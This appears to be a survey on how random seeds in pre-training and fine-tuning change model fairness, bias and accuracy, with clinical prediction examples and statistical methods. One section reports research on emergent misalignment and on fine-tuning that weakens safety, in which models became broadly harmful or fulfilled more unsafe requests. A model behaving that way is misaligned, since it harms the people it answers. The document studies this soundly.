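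Suppose a mortality model raises an alarm for 80% of the men who die and 70% of the women who die, and for 15% of surviving men and 12% of surviving women. The differences are 10 and 3 percentage points, and the gap is the larger of the two, 0.10. A gap of zero means the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups.

Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, a model with 400 million weights, on the HateXplain dataset with several seeds, and compared its performance on posts that mention religion and posts that do not. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic posts and on harmless posts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized-odds gap between the two groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Changing the seed was enough to move it from among the fairest models in the comparison to among the least fair.

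This is an extreme case. On Jigsaw, a much larger dataset, the gap varied by at most about 0.05. In a small test set, a few changed predictions can shift a group's error rate, and taking the larger of two differences makes the gap more volatile. But test-set size does not explain every such spread. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the standard deviation across seeds of their measure of unequal accuracy fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

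A developer can sometimes reduce the gap without retraining the model. Baldini and colleagues cut the religion gap of a BERT fine-tuned on Jigsaw from 0.18 to 0.08 by adjusting its predictions.

### Large language models and clinical data

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless hospital records may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They used LoRA to fine-tune a one-billion-weight Llama model and a seven-billion-weight Mistral model on two sets of everyday questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that a model fulfilled.

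Fine-tuning made all four combinations substantially more harmful. The increase varied with the seed, most for Llama after four passes through one of the datasets, where the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference came from random word choice in the answers, which Fraser and colleagues had left on for this test. They also tested every model with that randomness off, so that only the training seed could cause differences, and the scores still varied somewhat.

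LoRA can be more sensitive to the seed than full fine-tuning, depending on its settings. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), the accuracy of a small model that writes database queries had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.8 points with full fine-tuning, 1.3 with rank-32 LoRA and 6.3 with rank-2 LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods over 15 seeds on detecting unsafe prompts. With learning rates fixed in advance, ten of the 15 LoRA runs on an encoder scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With tuned learning rates, every LoRA run came within one point of the typical full fine-tuning run.

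A trend seen with a single seed can also disappear when the fine-tuning is repeated with other seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a model with seven billion weights whose error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, the average error was 0.040 or 0.041 at every training set size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between LoRA runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

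Some measures vary much less between seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted a Llama model's internal representation of social groups, and the shift had a standard deviation of 0.003 across three seeds. Because this measure describes internal representations, it does not show whether the models' answers were equally stable.

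Studies that repeat the fine-tuning of clinical models with new seeds have mostly measured accuracy. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pre-trained chest X-ray models with one original seed and three new ones. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.001 for two of the models and 0.014 for a third, CheXWorld. CheXWorld and another model, RadJEPA, both scored about 0.616 with the original seed, but with the new seeds CheXWorld averaged 0.579, while RadJEPA hardly changed.

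*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* trained models to recognise whether a radiology report rules out a finding. It ran each of 420 configurations with three seeds and measured the standard deviation of the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The median was 0.012 overall, 0.015 with up to 840 training examples, and 0.006 with 1,260 or more. The seeds also changed which reports went into the training set, so these figures include variation from data selection as well as from fine-tuning.

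### Running the repetition

A repetition is informative only if the team knows what changed between runs. The following arrangement suits an encoder that predicts death from admission notes:

| Component | In each new run | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, tokenizer, labels, division of patients into training, validation and test sets | Same | Compare the files |
| Learning rate, batch size, class balancing, stopping rule | Same | Save the settings with each run |
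| Starting weights of the output layer or LoRA grids | New | Compare the weights before the first step |
| Order of the notes | New | Compare the notes in the first batch |
| Dropout | New | Confirm that the seed is set before training |
| Hardware and software | Same | Run one seed twice |

If the team searches for new settings with every seed, the spread in results will include the effect of the search. Early stopping may end the runs at different steps, which is acceptable as long as the stopping rule stays the same. Two runs with the same seed show how much variation comes from the hardware.

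The checks matter because software doesn't always pass the seed to every random process. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling. All three runs read the data in the same order, so the reported spread was probably too small. Calling the set_seed function immediately before training fixes this in Hugging Face Transformers, the training library involved. Juneja and colleagues ran into the opposite problem with a script that apparently gave every run the same output layer and changed only the data order.

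To learn how different a retrained model could be, the team should change the starting weights, data order and dropout together. To find out which of them causes the differences, it needs a grid like that of Dodge and colleagues. Combining each of three sets of starting weights with each of three data orders takes nine runs. Each checkpoint under comparison needs its own set of runs. Using the same seed numbers for all of them is convenient, but a seed that gives one model a good score may not do the same for another. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the scores of LoRA and full fine-tuning runs that shared a seed had a correlation of −0.36. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect, and a clinical study with 1,000 seeds gives some guidance.

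From each run, the team should save the final weights, the seeds, the loss curves and the predicted risk for every test patient. It can use these risks to calculate the AUROC, calibration and equalized-odds gap later, but it can't recover the risks from an AUROC alone. It should also save the predictions for altered notes. Even for the age test by van Aken and colleagues, the predictions from 20 runs would take up less than 60 megabytes at four bytes per prediction. If the model writes its answers as text, the team should either turn off random word choice or generate several answers from each run, so that it can separate this randomness from the randomness of training.

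The team should define a failed run before it sees the results, for example as one with a validation AUROC below 0.55. It should report how many runs failed and calculate the spread both with and without them. Dodge and colleagues suggest saving computation by starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. With enough computation for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task, the best plan was to start 41 and continue the 11 most promising after 30% of the training. This helps a developer who wants one high-scoring model, but it would distort a measurement of the spread. It removes the weakest runs and selects the rest by their ordinary score, which may be a poor guide to how the models treat different patients.

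## Dividing the spread between pre-training and fine-tuning

Repeating the fine-tuning from one checkpoint shows how much a model changes because of chance in fine-tuning, but it holds pre-training fixed. To measure both, a developer takes several checkpoints, fine-tunes each one with several seeds, and measures the same behaviour in every model. If models behave alike only when they share a checkpoint, the behaviour comes mainly from the checkpoint. Van Aken and colleagues could not make this comparison.

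### Three checkpoints with four seeds each

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes three checkpoints to predict death from admission notes, using four seeds for each. It then measures every model's age effect, the rise in mean predicted risk when all the notes describe an 80-year-old instead of a 40-year-old. These invented results are in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
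|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Statisticians describe such data with a variance-components model:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the age effect in run j from checkpoint i, and μ is the average over all checkpoints. The term aᵢ is the shift shared by all runs from checkpoint i, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining deviation of run j. The checkpoint's share of the spread is the variance of a divided by the sum of the variances of a and e.

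The variance of e comes from the spread within each row. In each row, the four runs differ from their mean by −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by three, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.67 for every checkpoint.

The variance of a comes from the last column. The means 11, 5 and 2 differ from their average, 6, by 5, −1 and −4. The squares add up to 42, and dividing by two gives 21. This is slightly too high, because a mean of four runs contains seed noise with a variance of 0.67 / 4 = 0.17. Subtracting it leaves 20.8. The checkpoint's share is therefore 20.8 / (20.8 + 0.67), or about 97%.

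Papers often report only F, which is the variance of the checkpoint means multiplied by the number of seeds, n, and divided by the variance within checkpoints. Here F = 4 × 21 / 0.67 = 126. The share follows directly:

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n) = 125 / 129 = 97%

The same formula turns the F of 125 that Yang and Park report, with 14 fine-tuning seeds per checkpoint, into their 89.9%.

### Why the share is still uncertain

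The figure of 20.8 is based on only three checkpoints, even though there were twelve runs. If checkpoint A were replaced by one with a mean age effect of 4, the share would be 76%.

A standard 95% confidence interval for the share in the example runs from 84% to 99.9%. It looks narrow because the checkpoints are so far apart and a share can't exceed 100%. The interval for the variance of the checkpoint means is much wider, from 5.7 to 830, a factor of about 146. That factor would be about 15 with six checkpoints instead of three, and about 3 with 25. When the differences between checkpoints are less clear, the estimated share is almost useless. For example, three checkpoints with four seeds each and an F of 5 give an estimate of 50% and an interval from zero to 98%.

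Adding seeds does little to narrow these intervals. If the checkpoint accounts for much of the spread, a team limited to 12 runs will estimate the checkpoint's share more precisely with six checkpoints and two seeds each than with three checkpoints and four seeds each.

The calculation also treats the checkpoints as a random sample from a larger population. Hospitals don't choose models that way, and a hospital that only wants to choose between A, B and C doesn't need the share. It can compare the three means, each with a standard error of about 0.4 points, and conclude that these checkpoints differ. The small number of checkpoints matters for general claims, such as the claim that sensitivity to age comes from pre-training.

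### Five BERTs that differ only in their seed

How the spread divides between pre-training and fine-tuning also depends on how the checkpoints differ. BioBERT and PubMedBERT differ in much more than their random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues isolated the effect of the seed by pre-training the larger BERT five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuning each checkpoint 20 times for each task.

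One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for gender stereotypes, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. For each model, they correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in the profession according to US labour statistics. A model that ignores gender would have a correlation near zero. The second task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, with a similar test for gender. The last column applies the formula above, with n = 20, to their F values:

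| Measure | Range over 100 models | F | Checkpoint's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity: agreement with human ratings | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5.66 | 19% |
| Sentence similarity: correlation with gender statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronouns: accuracy | 0.960 to 0.965 | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronouns: correlation with gender statistics | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.91 | 26% |

The pre-training seed influenced how strongly a model relied on gender, but the fine-tuning seed had the larger effect, accounting for 70% or more of the variance. Five checkpoints leave these shares imprecise too. The interval around the 30% runs from roughly 10% to 80%, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that their data probably don't meet the assumptions of the F-test. (One of their captions describes F upside down, but the text has it the right way round.)

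Among 20 models fine-tuned from a single checkpoint, the main pattern of disagreement was also linked to stereotypes. Models at one extreme treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as contradictory, while models at the other did not. The ordinary score was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned these five checkpoints to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the checkpoint's share of the variance differed widely between tests. By the same formula, the checkpoint accounts for 3% of the variance in accuracy on one ordinary test set and 49% on another. On tests built to expose shortcuts, it accounts for between 16% and 55%, with the highest figure for sentences containing spelling errors. A team that has measured the share for one behaviour therefore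 can't assume it will be the same for another.

They also tested the five checkpoints before fine-tuning on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training text. Anyone who compares two published checkpoints can therefore mistake chance variation in pre-training for an effect of the training text.

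### Twenty-five BERTs and the multi-bootstrap

Five checkpoints are few, and pre-training more is expensive. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pre-trained the smaller BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. They also devised a procedure, the multi-bootstrap, to test whether a finding holds for the pre-training method in general or only for the checkpoints and test cases at hand. It works as follows:

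1. Average each checkpoint's results over its fine-tuning seeds.
2. Draw 25 checkpoints at random from the 25, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw test cases in the same way until the new test set is as large as the original.
4. Score each drawn checkpoint on the drawn cases and take the average.
5. Repeat the draws many times, for example 1,000.

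The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates how much the result would change with new pre-training runs and new test cases. To test whether a change to the checkpoints improves the result, a researcher uses the same draws for the original and changed versions. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which the changed version does no better than the original.

Sellam and colleagues used it to study a remedy for gender bias. They continued pre-training all 25 checkpoints on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation between the models' pronoun decisions and the gender statistics for 60 occupations fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001. They then pre-trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. The correlation was lower still, at 0.19, but the p-value for this further drop was 0.13. They would have reported a clear gain, with a p-value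 of 0.005, if they had resampled only the checkpoints and treated the 60 occupations as fixed.

The procedure's mathematical guarantee covers scores that are averages over test cases, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues expect the procedure to work for AUROC too, but they have not proved it. Because the procedure averages over the fine-tuning seeds, it doesn't separate the spread due to pre-training from the spread due to fine-tuning.

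Sellam and colleagues compared the original 25 checkpoints directly. Accuracy on the pronoun test was about 62.6% for all of them, while the correlation with gender statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. With five runs per checkpoint, the checkpoint averages had a spread of 0.11. When they shuffled the runs between checkpoints, the spread fell to 0.05. If both figures are standard deviations, the checkpoint accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance, after allowing for rounding.

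That is much more than the 26% in the pronoun test by D'Amour and colleagues, and a difference in method probably explains part of the gap. Sellam and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained only a small network on top of it, so the second seed could change little. A hospital that trains only the output layer of a clinical encoder should likewise expect most of the spread to come from the checkpoint.

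Five runs can also exaggerate the differences between checkpoints. When the team trained 25 of the small networks for each of five checkpoints, the results for four of the checkpoints became more similar. The other remained distinct, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for the first checkpoint (multi-bootstrap p = 0.009).

Sellam and colleagues did train the whole network on other tasks, and there they counted how often two models gave the same answer:

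| Test | Same checkpoint, different fine-tuning seeds | Different checkpoints and fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs on which the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| RTE, a small collection of a similar kind | 74.3% | 73.0% |

Two models from the same checkpoint disagreed on 11.7% of the HANS pairs, while two from different checkpoints disagreed on 18.1%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about two-thirds of the disagreement on HANS and nearly all of it on RTE.

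### Decoders with new pre-training seeds

Decoders seem at first glance to vary less. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across pre-training seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest model size and with sudden jumps in loss during training.

The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If four possible answers are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

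Measures of gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or badly constructed benchmarks are the cause, but they did not test this. The same problem could also affect the BERT results, since 60 occupations make a small test. The multi-bootstrap accounts for the small number of occupations but can't correct badly written questions. Van der Wal and colleagues also did no fine-tuning, so their runs don't show how much of the variation would remain after it.

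Larger models can also vary between pre-training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pre-training runs of models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity was relatively stable, so it would not have revealed the differences in accuracy.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds diverge rapidly during a stage early in pre-training, even while all of them improve. This stage begins when the models start to use context instead of predicting words by their overall frequency.

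### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Few teams can repeat pre-training, but many can use cross-tuning, which means fine-tuning two existing models on two datasets in all four combinations. Models with the same base should then share behaviours that come from pre-training, while models tuned on the same dataset should share behaviours that come from the fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky looked for the origin of cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its "90% survival rate" is reworded as a "10% mortality rate".

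They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 (a curated collection of conversations) and Flan (which combines more than 1,000 language tasks), using three seeds for each combination. They then tested for 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version that should trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for instance, one version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect and a positive score means a bias in the direction typical of people.

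Three of the biases show what the design can reveal. The table gives the mean score over three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend on the base model, whichever data it is fine-tuned on. Negativity bias appears to depend on the fine-tuning data, but this is uncertain because scores vary between seeds. The three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias. Their scores for preferring the status quo were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a single run could have suggested either direction. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same three runs scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45.

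To summarise all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and asked which models lie close together. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is the average of s over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

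| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model fits better in both columns, but both groupings are weak. Models with the same base were 1.183 apart on average, compared with 1.327 for models with different bases, a difference of about 11%. The score for grouping by fine-tuning data was statistically significant when Itzhak and colleagues kept the scenarios separate, but not when they used one score per bias. The scores don't measure shares of variance, so 0.104 against 0.028 doesn't mean that pre-training matters almost four times as much. It is fair to conclude that pre-training influences the biases more than fine-tuning does, but saying that they come primarily from pre-training overstates how closely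 the models follow their base.

In a second test, Itzhak and colleagues examined six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral by full fine-tuning on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations. These models also grouped more clearly by base model than by fine-tuning data. The main experiment had used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, and both choices could have left too much of the base model's behaviour in place. The second test helps to answer that objection.

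Each test compares only two base models. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training text, so the result can't show which of these differences matters. A hospital could use the same design with two clinical encoders and two sets of labelled notes, but it would face the same limit.

### The same bad advice in different model families

Many studies fine-tune models from several families on one dataset and compare the results. They are weaker evidence about pre-training, because the families also differ in size and in the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Recent examples concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data such as insecure code can lead a model to give harmful answers across many topics.

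In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They trained the same models on secure code for comparison and used two seeds throughout. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one seed.

The two affected models were among the largest, and the severity of misalignment correlated with size at 0.67, so the result does not establish that most pre-trained models resist the effect. The count of affected models also depends on which shifts were statistically significant. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B shifted by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, which was not significant, while Qwen3-235B shifted by 1.02 points, which was significant.

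DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version offer a more controlled comparison than the study's other pairs, because they share their pre-training and only DeepSeek-V3.1 went through the later instruction training. DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted by 3.06 and 4.42 points with the two seeds, and the base version by 1.34 and 2.29. The later training may therefore have contributed to the difference between families, although two seeds per model are too few to be sure.

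All 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this advice overlaps with the benchmark's questions about safety and harm. On a separate test of truthfulness, only seven of the 12 got worse. After identical fine-tuning, the base model therefore appeared to make a considerable difference to whether a model got worse on the truthfulness test, but none to whether it became misaligned on the benchmark.

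Mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data also changes the result. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, mixed half and half with chat data. Only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice became broadly misaligned.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on the same bad advice about cars, careers or education, and all of them became misaligned. They then used gradients to estimate how much each example had contributed. These estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. The comparison between seeds shows that chance in fine-tuning can't account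 for most of the difference between models.

Paulo and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining. OLMo gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all the career advice. The rate fell to about 40% when they removed the 20% of examples that OLMo's own estimates ranked as most influential, and rose to almost 55% when they instead removed the 20% ranked as least influential. Rankings from most other models produced a smaller gap between the two rates. A developer who removes harmful examples based on one model's behaviour may therefore miss some of those that most influence another model.

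## Telling real differences from test-set noise

Suppose a hospital retrains a model 20 times and the error rate ranges from 9.2% to 10.8% on about 2,600 test patients. All 20 models may be equally good. Each makes mistakes on somewhat different patients, so some make fewer errors on this test set by chance. Choosing the model with the lowest error would then not reduce errors on future patients. This is a serious objection to treating the spread between runs as a real difference between models, and Jordan (2023) tested it with hundreds of thousands of training runs in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*.

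### Lucky seeds

Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To find out whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and scored every run on both halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

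These runs had made 64 passes through the training data. When Jordan stopped training after four passes, runs that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other, so those models did differ in quality.

In fully trained runs, an error on one image says almost nothing about errors on other images. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Let n be the number of test cases and εᵢ the share of runs that get case i wrong. Independent errors would give the runs' test error rates this variance:

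(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For CIFAR-10 the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess matters, because a run that is better overall makes fewer errors on many cases at once. Jordan used it to estimate how much the runs' error rates would vary on an unlimited supply of similar cases:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error rates − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

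The estimated real standard deviation was 0.033 points, so the real variance was about a twentieth of the test-set variance. After only four passes, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points, compared with an observed 0.56.

### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For yes-or-no predictions, a team can estimate this noise without retraining. Suppose a share q of the runs predicts that a patient will die. The share of runs that are wrong is q if the patient survives and 1 − q if the patient dies, so the variance of the error across runs is q(1 − q) in either case.

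Now assume that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that a share q of the patients for whom a share q of the runs predicts death do die. The average error rate for these patients adds the deaths that some runs miss to the false alarms among the survivors:

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance for each patient is therefore half the error rate. Averaging independent errors over n patients divides it by n:

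run-to-run variance ≈ error rate / (2n)

The full theorem also includes the real variance, which Jordan drops because it is small in standard training. Jordan checked the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It fitted the observed spread closely, with an R² of 0.996.

At an error rate of 10%, a test set of 2,591 patients gives a variance of 0.1 / 5,182, or a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. For a subgroup of 49 patients, the standard deviation is 3.2 points.

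The sampling error of a single model's score is a different quantity. It measures how far the score would typically move if the same model met a new sample of patients, and its formula is √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate. This comes to 0.59 points for 2,591 patients and 4.3 for 49. It would be a mistake to add the run-to-run noise to it. When the runs are equally good, the sampling error already contains that noise:

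| Standard deviation at 10% error, in percentage points | 2,591 patients | 49 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs, on the same patients | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| Between samples of patients, after averaging over many runs | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| One model's score, between samples of patients | 0.59 | 4.3 |

The squares of the first two rows add up to the square of the third. Averaging over more runs shrinks the first row towards zero but leaves the second unchanged.

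The formula can fail on clinical data. If every run predicts survival for every patient in MIMIC-III, about 10.5% of the predictions are wrong, yet the runs do not differ at all. The runs are not calibrated as a group, because none of them predicts death even though about a tenth of the patients die. A model of a rare outcome comes close to this case if its alarm threshold is high.

Jordan's estimate of the real variance doesn't need the calibration assumption, and the proof covers any average over patients, such as the Brier score or the average change in predicted risk when a note states a different age. The estimate doesn't apply directly to AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

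### Unstable training and unfamiliar data

Jordan found two situations in which the objection fails. One is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on the paraphrase task that Dodge and colleagues had used, with 1,725 test examples:

| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on the test set, in points | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated real standard deviation, in points | 0.21 | 2.08 |
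| Real share of the variance | 7% | 86% |

Fine-tuning many times and keeping the best model, as Dodge and colleagues suggested, can therefore work for the larger BERT. For the smaller one, it mostly picks seeds that happen to suit the validation set. The top 15% of its seeds on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Jordan trained for three passes without warm-up, so Mosbach and colleagues' recipe might have removed much of the larger model's real variance too.

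Instability can be hard to notice on the test set. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate for CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance grew fivefold.

The other exception is test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary test images and 0.071 on a second set that other researchers had collected in the same way. On three sets of deliberately different images, it ranged from 0.179 to 0.257 and was highest for sketches. At that level, a batch of 50 runs will on average contain two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan could not explain why the variance appears.

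This second situation arises when a hospital applies a model to another hospital's notes, or when a developer changes the patient's age in notes, which creates some combinations that never occurred in training. Test-set noise also can't explain why copies of BERT scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped.

### Groups too small to move the average

Jordan's estimates are for accuracy over all cases, which can stay stable even when accuracy within one group of patients varies. If the error rate rises by five percentage points in a group that makes up 3% of patients, the overall error rate rises by only 0.15 points.

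This is possible even when errors are nearly independent. Only five pairs of CIFAR-10 test images departed from independence by more than two percentage points, but much smaller departures add up when they are all in the same direction. The real variance of a group's error rate equals the average covariance between the errors on two of its members. Suppose that for every pair in a group, the chance of both errors is 0.25 percentage points higher than independence predicts. The covariance is then 0.0025, and the group's real error rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

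Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found real instability of this kind. They trained small networks to predict income or employment from census records, or smiling from photographs of faces. The gap in error rates between women and men varied far more from run to run than the overall score did. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. Ganesh and colleagues could raise or lower a group's accuracy by choosing the order of the training data in a single pass, with little effect on the overall score. Independent errors can't produce such a shift, because it moves many of the group's predictions together.

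In the 50-run comparisons, data order caused nearly all of the variation in the gap, and starting weights caused little. This may not hold for a clinical encoder. In Jordan's long runs, varying any one source of randomness produced as much spread in accuracy as varying all of them together. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

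Enlarging the test set is a direct way to tell noise from real variation. Quadrupling the test set cuts pure test-set noise by about half, but when Ginjala and colleagues made their accent test nearly four times as large, the spread between seeds hardly changed. A comparison across datasets is weaker evidence. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that the relative spread between seeds was lowest on a test set of 34 images and among the highest on one of 500. However, it used three seeds per dataset, too few to measure a spread reliably, and the datasets differed in difficulty.

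### A thousand pairs of seeds on hospital notes

In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) used MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care, and also whether a patient had each of 25 conditions. The test sets had 2,591 cases for mortality and 4,919 for the conditions. For every task they drew 1,000 pairs of seeds, each with one seed for the starting weights and one for the order of the data. They compared the AUROC for men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients with the overall AUROC.

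In the mortality charts, the overall AUROC ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8, and subgroup AUROCs differ from it by up to about 0.4. Many of these models are poor enough that a developer would discard them, so Amir and colleagues also looked at just the seeds with a validation AUROC within 0.01 of the best. Subgroup gaps still differed among these seeds, with shock as the paper's main example, but for mortality the gaps stayed within about 0.05. The study found no sign that a better overall AUROC came at the expense of particular groups.

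Much of the variation came from small group sizes. Black patients made up 9% of the data, and Asian and Hispanic patients about 3% each. With 13% mortality, a group of 49 patients contains about six deaths. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error of an estimate from such a group is about 0.11 by a standard approximation, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.1. Amir and colleagues also repeated the shock analysis with equal numbers from every group. They concluded that small samples limit how accurately anyone can estimate disparities in this database.

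Fairness on the validation data barely predicted fairness on the test data. Choosing seeds for both a high AUROC and small gaps between groups brought no statistically significant improvement. A seed can look fair on a few dozen validation patients by chance, just as it can look accurate by chance. The models may still have treated the groups differently, because real differences of moderate size could have gone undetected in groups this small.

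The study also probably did not test full fine-tuning. Amir and colleagues refer to fine-tuned classifiers, but they describe training a classifier "on top of" the representations of a clinical BERT. In an additional experiment, they reused the code from Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *Hurtful Words* (2020). *Hurtful Words* states that BERT's weights were frozen. Its representations were fed into a small network together with the patient's age and severity scores. The seed therefore could not change the encoder in that experiment, and it probably could not in the 1,000 pairs either. In full fine-tuning, random variation can affect more weights.

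The additional experiment shows what happens to published fairness findings when only the seed changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had resampled the test patients 1,000 times to decide which gaps were significant, but they reported one trained classifier per task. Amir and colleagues repeated 29 of the 57 tasks with 100 seeds. The table covers gaps in recall, the share of true cases that the model catches, with standard deviations across seeds:

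| Comparison | Tasks with a significant gap, out of 29 | Share of those tasks favouring the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 68% ± 25% |
| Black and other patients | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 38% ± 21% |
| Hispanic and other patients | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 8% ± 11% |
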